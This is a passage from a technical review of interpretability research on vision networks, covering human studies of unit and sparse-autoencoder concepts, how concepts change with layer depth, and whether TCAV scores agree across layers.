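| VGG16, matched examples | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood the concepts better in all three tests. The concepts affected the class score about as much as the units did in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16, so the improvement didn't come from choosing directions that the classifier ignores. A user study in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found that single units in AlexNet were harder to understand than the principal components of its activations.

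ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equal when people looked at units, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points when they looked at concepts. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. They measured how concentrated each concept vector was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all units) to 1 (a single unit). The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50's concepts involved more units.

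This is the best evidence that a more accurate network can have more understandable concepts, since ResNet-50 is about four points more accurate on ImageNet. But it's only one pair of networks, and the lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.016 accounts only for the random sampling of participants, while a claim about the networks also depends on which 80 units the researchers tested. In the pilot for the 2023 study, the standard deviation of the scores was about 15 percentage points. If the concepts' scores varied as much here, the difference between two averages of 80 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a lead of 3.6 could be due to chance.

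The concepts also came from pictures chosen for a particular unit rather than from an ordinary explanation of a class. The researchers recommend testing concepts extracted from a layer's full activations.

Extraction doesn't always help. In a 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues trained SAEs on a GoogLeNet layer whose units already had an average automated score of 0.91, and found no clear improvement. In a ResNet-50 layer with an average of 0.854, some SAEs reached about 0.92. Extraction may therefore help most where single units are hard to understand. If so, it would narrow the differences in unit scores between networks.

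### How well can people do without understanding?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with the 2023 test. They repeated it for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's activation range. These pictures carry little information about what the unit responds to, so people should have been right about half the time, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

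People could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers. This shortcut worked better for ResNet-50, so the original scores had different starting points. Colin and colleagues subtract these starting points from the scores, which reverses the order of the two networks. Another common correction divides the improvement over the starting point by the largest possible improvement, which leaves the networks almost tied.

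| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Improvement, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50's lead disappears either way, but it is doubtful that the order reverses. The uncertainty in the two starting points alone puts a margin of error of about 3 points on the 3.4-point difference, and the original scores add more uncertainty. The experiment shows that the 2023 scores can't be used to rank these networks, not that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

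The automated score probably has the same weakness. Suppose both new pictures resemble the strongly activating examples equally. The two terms with E⁺ then cancel, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). This is positive whenever the weakly activating picture looks more like the weakly activating examples than the strongly activating one does, so the score exceeds one half without any information about what activates the unit. If this happens more in some networks than others, it could distort the ranking of all 835. Nobody has measured how much of the relationship with accuracy would remain after correcting for it.

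### Pointing and describing

To avoid this shortcut, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which people didn't choose between two answers. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled pictures. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large datasets for general use. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with text.

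The researchers trained an SAE on the final activations of each network, with ten concepts per channel. They also trained a linear classifier on each network to predict ImageNet classes. For each of 559 pictures from different categories, they took the three concepts that mattered most to the prediction. Some concepts came up more than once, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 different concepts per network. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a concept, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic picture designed to activate it.

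In the first task, they clicked where they expected the concept to appear in a new picture. The score, called localizability, depends on the heatmap value at that point. If p is the share of pixels with lower values, and p_μ is the share of pixels below the heatmap's average, the score is

s = 0.5 p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Clicking on a pixel with the average value gives a score of 0.5, and clicking on the peak gives 1. In the second task, participants described the concept in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One score uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches crops of the example pictures. Another measures the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept.

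After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained. The table gives the median for each network, with localizability as a percentage. A description of an unrelated concept would have a match of about 0.19.

| Network | Localizability | Description match | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
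| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, description match and agreement. People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement.

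A better reconstruction of the activations didn't make concepts easier to understand either. The SAE for SigLIP accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 72 percent for ViT-B, but people did much worse with SigLIP's concepts.

The size of ViT-B's lead in localizability depends on how the researchers made the heatmaps. The original heatmaps came from RISE, which covers parts of a picture at random and records how the activation changes. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. ViT-B remained first and SigLIP did badly with both methods, but the evidence for a general gap between supervised networks and foundation models is weaker than it appears from the main table.

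The chance level isn't fixed in the new test either. Clicks at random positions score 0.75 − 0.5 p_μ on average, where p_μ is the fraction of pixels with below-average values. This equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below average. When a concept is confined to a small area, most pixels are below average. If 80 percent are, random clicks score 0.35.

People don't click at random, though. The tested concepts were among the most important for predicting the picture's class, so someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object would often be close. This strategy could work better for some networks than for others. The researchers don't report results for people who clicked without seeing the explanation, which would measure this effect, as the uninformative examples did for the older test.

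### Accuracy and locality in six networks

Colin and colleagues conclude that human interpretability and performance are largely independent. Across the six networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with localizability (p = 0.33), −0.60 with description match and −0.48 with agreement. The correlations with performance at dividing a picture into labelled regions were also negative, from −0.54 to −0.77. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

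Six networks are too few to establish that a correlation is absent. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The estimates are very close to the −0.5 to −0.6 that the automated study found in 835 networks, so the two studies' results are compatible even though their conclusions about accuracy differ.

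The comparison of DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP, three of the six models, is more convincing because they have about the same ImageNet accuracy, yet CLIP scores more than 8 points higher than the other two on localizability. The rotation experiment also found that interpretability can differ when accuracy doesn't, but this comparison shows it for extracted concepts.

The researchers found a stronger relationship with locality, which is how concentrated a concept's activation is in a small part of the picture. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with description match and 0.82 with agreement. A small region gives people something definite to look at, but when the activation is widespread, they have to guess what several areas have in common.

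Locality and localizability both come from RISE heatmaps, which could explain part of their correlation. The heatmaps wouldn't explain the correlation with agreement, because that score compares only people's descriptions. Random clicks score low on small areas, but this can't explain the result either, since it puts local concepts at a disadvantage.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea by measuring how sharply each unit's activation varied across the grid in their convolutional networks. This measure correlated only weakly with interpretability, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. However, they compared units within a network, while the 2026 study compared averages between networks. Networks with more local concepts could be easier to understand on average for some other reason, even if locality made little difference to any single concept. The disagreement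 could also come from differences in the kind of network, the task, or whether the study used units or SAE concepts.

Interpretability was also higher in networks that more closely matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one set of human judgments but lower and not significant on another. A closer match on similarity in fine visual details was not consistently related to interpretability.

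Strong correlations are easy to find among only six networks. In the published figures, localizability also has a correlation of about −0.76 with how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, though nobody suggests that worse reconstruction makes concepts clearer. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of properties that vary together across these networks.

### Training or structure?

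These six networks provide little evidence about the effect of architecture, because all are vision transformers and five have almost the same structure. Localizability still ranges from 71 to 86 among those five. Most of that difference must come from how the networks were trained, or from how well the SAE and the heatmaps suit each one.

Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to the pretraining of foundation models in general, since it appears whether or not the pretraining used text. But the supervised networks had another advantage, because they had learned to sort pictures into labelled categories, and the test used ImageNet pictures and concepts chosen for their importance in predicting ImageNet classes. The test may also neglect some concepts that foundation models learn, such as the depth and perspective concepts that *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* found in DINOv2. The gap might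 be smaller with different pictures and a different task.

The training objective could also explain why DINOv3 scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2. DINOv3's objective explicitly encourages local features, which fits the correlation with locality. But the two networks also differ in their training data and in the size of the patches they divide a picture into.

The comparison of VGG16 and ResNet-50 comes closer to testing the effect of structure, because both networks learned from the same ImageNet labels. It found no difference for units and a 3.6-point difference for concepts. We can't compare the 3.6-point difference directly with the 15-point range among the transformers, because it comes from a different task.

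## Which concepts are found at which depth of a network?

Layers near the input mostly yield concepts such as colors, edges and textures, while layers near the output yield object parts, whole objects and scenes. Researchers have found this order in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the depth at which each kind of concept appears varies with the architecture and the training. A study that compares classifiers using concepts from one layer of each may therefore be comparing different stages of processing.

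### Why depth changes the concepts

In a convolutional network, each activation depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. A filter or pooling window k positions wide adds (k − 1) × s pixels to the region's width, where s is the distance in pixels between neighboring positions in the layer's input. In VGG16, the filters are 3 positions wide, the pooling windows are 2 wide, and each pooling step doubles s. For an image 224 pixels wide, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after the first convolution, 40 after the seventh and 196 after the thirteenth and last. An activation with a receptive field 3 pixels wide can represent a color or part of an edge, but not a wheel.

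Vision transformers show the same order, but receptive fields can't explain it there because attention lets every patch draw on the whole picture from the first layer. A more general explanation is that each layer can do only a limited amount of computation on the previous layer's output. A layer can combine lines into curves only after an earlier layer has detected the lines, and the same applies to combining curves into letters.

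Training also removes detail, because it optimizes a classifier only to predict the right class, and nothing directly preserves other differences between pictures. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all pictures of a class produce the same activation vector at the last layer. Every row of the activation table would then be identical, and factorization could find only one concept, representing the class itself.

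### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

*CRAFT* cites neural collapse as a reason why separate concepts can merge into one that is hard to understand. To separate them, it takes the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of the merged concept, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorizes those activations. The resulting vectors are the sub-concepts.

Suppose an earlier layer has one channel for wheels and one for headlights, and a later channel adds the two. A crop of a wheel gives (2, 0) at the earlier layer and a crop of a headlight gives (0, 2), but both give 2 in the later channel. Factorizing the later activations can find only a general "car part" concept, while factorizing the earlier ones recovers wheels and headlights separately.

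In one of two tests of real sub-concepts on people, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Machine learning experts were right 70.2 percent of the time with the original concepts and 74.8 percent with the sub-concepts. The improvement was statistically significant only for the other participants, who went from 61.1 to 67.0 percent.

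In the other test, participants decided whether a crop fit better with the pictures for a sub-concept or for the original concept. About three quarters of the answers favored the sub-concept. This is weak evidence for moving to an earlier layer, because a sub-concept covers a narrower set of similar crops and would probably seem to fit better even if CRAFT had split the concept at the same layer. Testing sub-concepts from both layers would show how much changing layers contributes.

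### Where labelled concepts become separable

Kim and colleagues used labelled concepts to estimate where a network learns each one. At every layer, they measured how accurately the linear classifier that defines a concept vector recognized new examples of the concept. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colors, but rose with depth for objects and other complex concepts.

The rise occurs because later layers rearrange the information so that a linear classifier can separate people from other things. They can't add information about objects, because the pixels already contain everything the network uses to recognize a person.

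The result for colors also shows that simple details remain in the activations even if automatic extraction stops finding them. A method that minimizes activation reconstruction error favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. If color accounts for 2 percent of the variation at a late layer, leaving it out adds little error. A user who supplies labelled examples could therefore find a good color vector at a layer where ICE or CRAFT returns no color concept.

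The TCAV score separately measures whether a concept affects the class score. In GoogLeNet, striped texture influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. For the class "ping-pong ball", a concept for race had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output. Kim and colleagues discarded a high TCAV score for the concept "dotted" in zebras at one middle layer because it failed the significance test.

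Layers differ in size as well as depth, which is a problem for this comparison. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole activation grid into one vector. In GoogLeNet, this gives 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 numbers at an early layer and 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 at the end of the backbone. The classifier trained on the early layer has four times as many weights to learn from the same pictures, which could lower its accuracy on new ones.

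### How stable are concept vectors at different depths?

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, tested the effects of depth and vector size in six convolutional networks. They tested seven layers in each of three classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0) and ten layers in each of three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD), which find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them.

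For the classifiers, the concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots. For the detectors, they were legs, heads and torsos, which the researchers found with ICE and pasted onto backgrounds of random noise. They trained 15 concept vectors for each concept at each layer, using different starting conditions and 80 training pictures per concept. They then computed

stability = average F1 score × average cosine similarity

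The F1 score measures how well a vector separates its concept from the others, counting both missed examples and false alarms. Stability is the cosine similarity averaged over all pairs of the 15 vectors, and it measures whether repeated training finds the same direction. If two runs found vectors at right angles and both separated the concept perfectly, the F1 score would be 1 but the stability would be 0.

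Vectors were most stable when the researchers averaged each channel over the grid before training. At the first tested layer of YOLOv5, averaging gave a stability of 0.732, while flattening the grid gave 0.199. This difference supports the concern about vector size in the TCAV results. With averaging, the networks reached similar peaks at different depths.

| Network | Layers tested | Most stable layer | Stability at that layer |
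|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7 | 5th | 0.900 |
| SqueezeNet | 7 | 6th or 7th | 0.876 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7 | 6th | 0.885 |
| YOLOv5 | 10 | 6th | 0.915 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 | 9th | 0.882 |
| SSD | 10 | 6th | 0.909 |

Mikriukov and colleagues name the seventh layer for SqueezeNet, but the F1 scores and cosine similarities they list give the same product, 0.876, for the sixth and seventh layers.

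In ResNet50, the peak comes before the last layer because the two parts of the measure move in opposite directions. The F1 score rose from 0.668 at the first tested layer to 0.983 at the sixth, while the cosine similarity fell from 0.969 at the first to 0.869 at the seventh. This fall may be due more to width than to abstraction, since the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 over these layers while the number of training pictures stays the same.

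The rise in F1 scores partly results from the researchers' choice of concepts. They deliberately used fairly complex ones and skipped the shallowest layers, so the study can't show where colors or edges are most stable. The YOLOv5 result may also be biased, because the researchers took the leg, head and torso concepts from three of YOLOv5's own layers, including the sixth tested layer, where stability peaked.

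They also checked how noisy the derivatives used by TCAV are at each depth, by averaging them over 50 slightly altered copies of each picture. In ResNet50, averaging changed the size of the concepts' effects by 20.7 percent at the first tested layer and 0.6 percent at the last. That fits CRAFT's objection to using derivatives far from the output. But the direction of the effect stayed the same in more than 90 percent of cases at every layer, and a TCAV score depends only on the direction.

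### Sparse autoencoders in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the most detailed account of concepts at different depths. The researchers trained SAEs on each layer of three vision transformers (one trained on labelled pictures, a version of DINOv2 and a version of CLIP) and labelled 6,600 of the resulting concepts by hand. In all three networks, early layers had more concepts for simple features such as colors and lines, and later layers had more for objects and other meaningful content.

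Some early concepts reflect how a transformer divides the picture into patches. One in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only those within a single patch. Others respond to a fixed row, column or patch, whatever the picture shows. One concept in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

The researchers also traced which concepts contribute to later ones. In a picture of a street sign, the writing activates a concept for stripes in the first layer, diagonal lines in the second and curves in the third. Concepts for letters and numerals appear from the fourth layer on, and the network later combines them with a concept for a wide board.

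People found the concepts in early and late layers easier to interpret than those in the middle, some of which represented things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. The automated scores for single units also dipped after the first layers. The researchers showed close-ups of the most active patches as well as whole pictures. This helped people interpret early concepts, which may be active in only one patch and so are hard to identify from a whole picture.

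*VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar order at six depths of a larger CLIP transformer, from colors and simple textures through objects to whole scenes. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured part of this progression in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on six layers in the second half of each of three DINOv3 networks. For each label in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled regions, they found the SAE concept that best predicted it and scored the match by average precision, which is 1 if the concept ranks every patch with the label above every patch without it.

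| Network | Total layers | First layer tested | Average precision there | Average precision at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 7 | 0.044 | 0.203 |
| ViT-B | 12 | 7 | 0.055 | 0.312 |
| ViT-L | 24 | 14 | 0.076 | 0.319 |

The labels name objects and parts of scenes, so an early layer doesn't score higher for having a clear concept of an edge. When Beattie and colleagues looked for features that separate lookalike butterflies, layer 22 of ViT-L consistently did better than layer 24, the last layer.

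The evidence on activation reconstruction error is less consistent. In the study with the 6,600 concepts, deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active concepts to reach the same relative error, but the last two layers needed fewer. Beattie and colleagues found that error kept rising towards the output when each layer used the same number of active concepts. But they plotted the raw squared error, which also depends on the size of the activations. If every activation doubled, the raw error would quadruple even if the SAE captured the same share of the variation.

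Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found no steady trend across the layers of a smaller CLIP transformer. With 64 active concepts at each layer, their SAEs explained 83 percent of the variation at layer 1, 68 percent at layer 2, 83 percent at layer 9 and 78 percent at layer 11. It isn't clear why the studies' results disagree, because they used different networks and trained their SAEs differently. How well an SAE reconstructs a layer is also a poor guide to the kind of concept found there, since the later DINOv3 layers had higher raw error but matched the object labels better.

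In a transformer, the concepts found at each depth also depend on which vectors the SAE is applied to, because the class token starts out the same for every picture. Joseph and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on the output of the fully connected part of each layer. With the same sparsity penalty, an average of 3.4 concepts were active on the class token in the first layer and 31.4 in the sixth. A study that uses only the class token could therefore find few concepts in early layers, even though the patches already represent lines and colors.

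### Matching layers between architectures

Different networks seem to go through similar stages in the same order. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews comparisons of vision networks in which early, middle and late layers each tended to match their counterparts in other networks. It describes the sequence in language models as "stretched and squeezed" between architectures. If this also happens in vision networks, the halfway layers of two networks may be at different stages.

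Researchers often compare layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures, and then adjust the table so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the tables for two layers, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of pictures i and j. A value of 1 means that both layers see the same pattern of similarities among the pictures, even if their activations are scaled or rotated differently.

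*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used CKA to compare all pairs of layers. The layers of a ViT were similar throughout the network, while the early and late layers of a ResNet differed much more. Moving the cut by a few layers may therefore matter less in a ViT than in a ResNet.

Depth alone can also shift the stages. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) compared convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Making a network deeper in effect inserted new layers between the old ones. When the network was eight times as deep as the original network, more than half of its layers closely resembled the last layer. A layer halfway through that network could correspond to one near the end of a shallower network.

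*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) compared layers with a description of objects based on which things appear together in scenes. A ViT matched this description well in layers 6 to 8, while a ResNet reached a similar level only in its deeper layers. The paper suggests that attention helps the ViT combine information from distant parts of the image earlier. Training can also change the depth at which concepts appear. According to *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), CKA studies found that networks trained on labels concentrate class information in their deeper layers, while self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, spread different attributes across their layers.

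A method may extract different concepts from two layers even if their CKA is 1. Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged but can introduce negative values, which rule out NMF.

Results from Mikriukov and colleagues show how much comparing networks at the same layer number can mislead. At the sixth of the ten tested layers, the average F1 score was 0.962 for SSD and 0.809 for Faster R-CNN, a gap of 0.153. This was SSD's best layer, but Faster R-CNN did best at the ninth, with 0.946, so the gap between their best layers is only 0.016. The sixth layer is also in a different part of each network, since in SSD it is the first extra layer after the VGG backbone, while in Faster R-CNN all ten layers belong to the backbone.

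The same problem affects Göller and colleagues' rule of cutting after the last convolutional layer. That layer is the thirteenth of 16 layers with weights in VGG16, but the forty-ninth of 50 in ResNet-50. About nine tenths of VGG16's weights come after the cut. VGG16's concepts may therefore come from an earlier stage of processing, which could be one reason its deletion scores stayed flat.

Repeating the VGG16 test after each of its first two dense layers would help check this. Both layers end in ReLU, so NMF would still work. Their outputs have no spatial grid, but CRAFT could still illustrate the concepts with crops.

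## Do explanations from different layers agree, and which layer should be used?

Scores from different layers of one network usually agree on whether a concept counts for or against a class, but exceptions are common enough that using only one layer can be misleading. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) computed TCAV scores at eight layers of a ResNet-50 for 96 pairs of a concept and an ImageNet class. In 14 percent of the pairs, at least a quarter of the layers with significant scores disagreed with the rest about whether the concept counted for or against the class.

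A concept vector at one layer generally has no exact counterpart at another, so scores for "stripes" at two layers may measure different things. The scores can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

### When two concept vectors are equivalent

Let T be the part of the network between two layers, so that an activation a at the earlier layer becomes T(a) at the later one. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector u at the earlier layer and a vector v at the later layer consistent if

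T(a + u) = T(a) + v

for every input. The rest of the network then receives the same activations whether we add u early or v late, so the class scores change in the same way.

Few networks could meet this condition. It requires T(a + u) − T(a) to equal v whatever a is, so the slope of T has to be the same at a and at a + u. Nicolson and colleagues proved that, for a smooth T, this is possible only if

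T(a) = p(a) + Ma + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant, and p is a function that repeats exactly with every step of u. The repeating part cancels out, which leaves v = Mu. If T is linear, any u for which Mu isn't zero has a counterpart. Otherwise, T would need a pattern that happens to repeat along the concept vector, which the researchers consider unlikely.

A single ReLU is enough to break the condition. Suppose the earlier layer has two channels and the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂). We add the concept vector (1, 0) to two activations:

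| Activation | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A matching vector at the later layer would have to equal 1 for one picture and 0 for the other, so there isn't one.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far real concept vectors are from being consistent by computing the length of T(a + u) − (T(a) + v), with u and v each scaled to 1 percent of the average activation length in its layer. They used ResNet-50 and a six-layer convolutional network trained on Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they controlled every object's shape, color and texture. Ordinary concept vectors gave a smaller error than vectors trained on random pictures. Vectors optimized to reduce the error made it smaller still, but it never reached zero.

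So the vectors for one concept at two layers are related but not equivalent. The researchers suggest that the two vectors represent different components of the concept. When they generated pictures to match the "car" vector at successive layers of ResNet-50, the earlier layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones produced recognizable sections of cars.

However, the definition is stricter than necessary for explaining a class score. It compares whole activations, which may differ in ways that don't change the head's output. A nonzero error therefore doesn't show that the two vectors affect the class score differently.

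### Why TCAV scores can differ without contradicting each other

For one picture and a tiny step, a network with ReLUs behaves like a linear one. The chain rule then relates the derivatives at the two layers:

∇F₁(a) · u = ∇F₂(T(a)) · J(a)u

F₁ and F₂ give the class logit as a function of the earlier and later layers' activations, respectively, and J(a) is the Jacobian of T at a. Testing u at the earlier layer is the same as testing J(a)u at the later one. J(a)u can change from picture to picture, but the usual test at the later layer uses the same vector for every picture.

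TCAV scores from two layers can differ and both be correct. In the ReLU example, suppose the logit is ReLU(a₁ − a₂) and a₁ is larger than a₂ in 40 percent of the class's pictures. At the earlier layer, adding (1, 0) raises the logit in those pictures and doesn't change it in the others, so the score is 0.4. At the later layer, raising the output always raises the logit, so the score is 1.

Adding (1, 0) never lowers the logit, so a score of 0.4 doesn't indicate a negative influence here, even though it is below 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues avoid misreading such scores by comparing each one with the average score of vectors trained on random pictures. In this example, a random direction raises the logit either in the same 40 percent of pictures or in none, so the average is 0.2 and a score of 0.4 counts as positive.

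Some disagreements between layers are harder to explain. In the Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The linear classifiers that define the concept vectors were more than 93 percent accurate at both layers, so low accuracy can't explain the reversal. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the second-to-last block, but neither class appeared sensitive to stripes in earlier layers.

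To count such cases, the researchers defined a consistency score:

S = |2(q − 0.5)|

where q is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random average. S is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |
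| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If eight layers fell above or below the random average by chance, the average agreement score would be about 0.27, so the layers agree more than chance would produce. But the agreement score only counts whether each layer is above or below the random average, not how far. Two layers with scores of 0.55 and 1 agree perfectly if both are above it, although the second suggests a much more widespread influence.

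Agreement across layers doesn't show that the concept scores are right. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested medical concepts such as irregular streaks. Many of the scores agreed across layers and matched what a doctor would expect, but the concept classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when trained to tell pictures of a concept from random pictures. Replacing the random pictures with ones that lacked the concept raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent, but the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, then often resembled each other more than they resembled the vectors for other concepts. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful scores.

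### How much of the disagreement is noise?

TCAV counts a derivative of 0.001 as positive and one of −0.001 as negative, so a tiny change in the concept vector can change the score a lot. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this rule as a source of large variance. Part of the difference between two layers' scores may therefore come from the particular pictures used to train each vector.

The method for computing a concept vector also affects how much TCAV scores vary between runs. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose boundary depends on the examples nearest to it. A simpler method subtracts average activations, much as FastCAV does. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared the SVM with a method that amounts to this subtraction. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, subtraction reduced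 the standard deviation of repeated TCAV scores from 0.134 to 0.047.

They then measured how well each layer's TCAV scores agreed with those from the pooled activations just before the last layer of weights. The agreement score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two TCAV scores, averaged over concepts and classes. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50, with blocks counted back from the pooling step.

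| Block | Melanoma, subtraction | Melanoma, SVM | ImageNet, subtraction | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2nd from last | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3rd from last | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4th from last | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5th from last | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The pooled activations are just the last block's activations averaged, so subtraction gives equivalent vectors at both layers if the same pictures are used. We therefore can't learn anything about the network from the perfect agreement in the top row.

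On ImageNet, agreement falls quickly with either method. If the pooled score is 0 or 1, an earlier score of 0.5 gives an agreement of 0.5, so an agreement of 0.244 means the earlier scores were, on average, closer to the opposite score than to the pooled one. This result covers only one concept, stripes, in several animal classes, so it may not hold for other concepts.

Aslam and colleagues recommend using the pooled activations as a substitute for the last five layers, and training the vectors by subtraction for most datasets and with an SVM for ImageNet. The melanoma results support this, but the ImageNet results support it only for the last few blocks. Choosing a training method because it makes layers agree is also risky, since both layers could produce similar but poor vectors.

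The effect of layer choice also depends on the architecture. In DenseNet121, agreement on face attributes with the subtraction method was 0.200 at the layer nearest the output but 0.999 at the layer before it. Each DenseNet layer adds a few new channels to those from earlier layers, so a vector taken from one layer's output may cover only a small part of the head's input.

### Making the layers agree

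*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the concept vectors from all layers into one, then translates it back into a vector for each layer. For the concept "dots" and the class "zebra", this reduced the standard deviation of GoogLeNet's TCAV scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019.

The layers' TCAV scores agree partly because the training objective penalizes differences between them, so their agreement doesn't show that the network uses the concept in the same way at every layer. If the original scores differed because a concept's effect depends on the layer, the combined vector hides that difference.

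The uncombined scores are more useful for comparing classifiers. The standard deviation of scores across layers, averaged over nine concept-class pairs, was 0.17 for GoogLeNet, 0.11 for MobileNetV2 and 0.10 for a version of ResNet-50. ResNet-50's lower standard deviation isn't necessarily better, since several of its scores stayed close to 0.5 at every layer.

The average scores of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 typically differed by only 0.11, which is less than the spread across GoogLeNet's layers. Someone who compares only one layer from each network could easily mistake the effect of the layer for an effect of the architecture.

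### Linking concepts across layers

A researcher can extract separate concepts at each layer and measure how they contribute to one another, instead of looking for one vector that works at every layer. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) does this for whole classes and draws the concepts as a graph with weighted connections between layers. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) builds such a graph for a single picture.

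Their framework is named after the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), a map of the pixels that drive an activation in a particular image. They cluster each layer's activation vectors and use the center of each cluster as a concept vector. The iERFs of the activations nearest to a center show what the concept looks like.

To calculate a connection, they rebuild the earlier layer's activations from its concepts and run them through the layers in between. They then measure how well the result matches a concept vector v_t at the later layer:

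S = Σ_i u_it cos(x̃_i, v_t)

Here x̃_i is the resulting activation at grid position i, and u_it is the amount of the later concept there. A method called integrated gradients divides S among the earlier concepts. It scales all their amounts gradually from zero to their actual values and averages the derivatives along the way. The weight of the connection from concept q is

Σ_p u_pq ∫₀¹ ∂S(αX̂)/∂u_pq dα

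where X̂ is the rebuilt activation grid, α is the scale, and u_pq is the amount of concept q at position p.

This doesn't require a concept to have a constant effect. In the ReLU example, suppose each channel is a concept and, for simplicity, we divide up the output instead of S. For the activation (3, 2), the output is 1, and the channels contribute 3 and −2. For (2, 3), the output is 0 and both contributions are 0. The channels are therefore connected to the output in one image but not in the other, which no pair of fixed vectors could represent.

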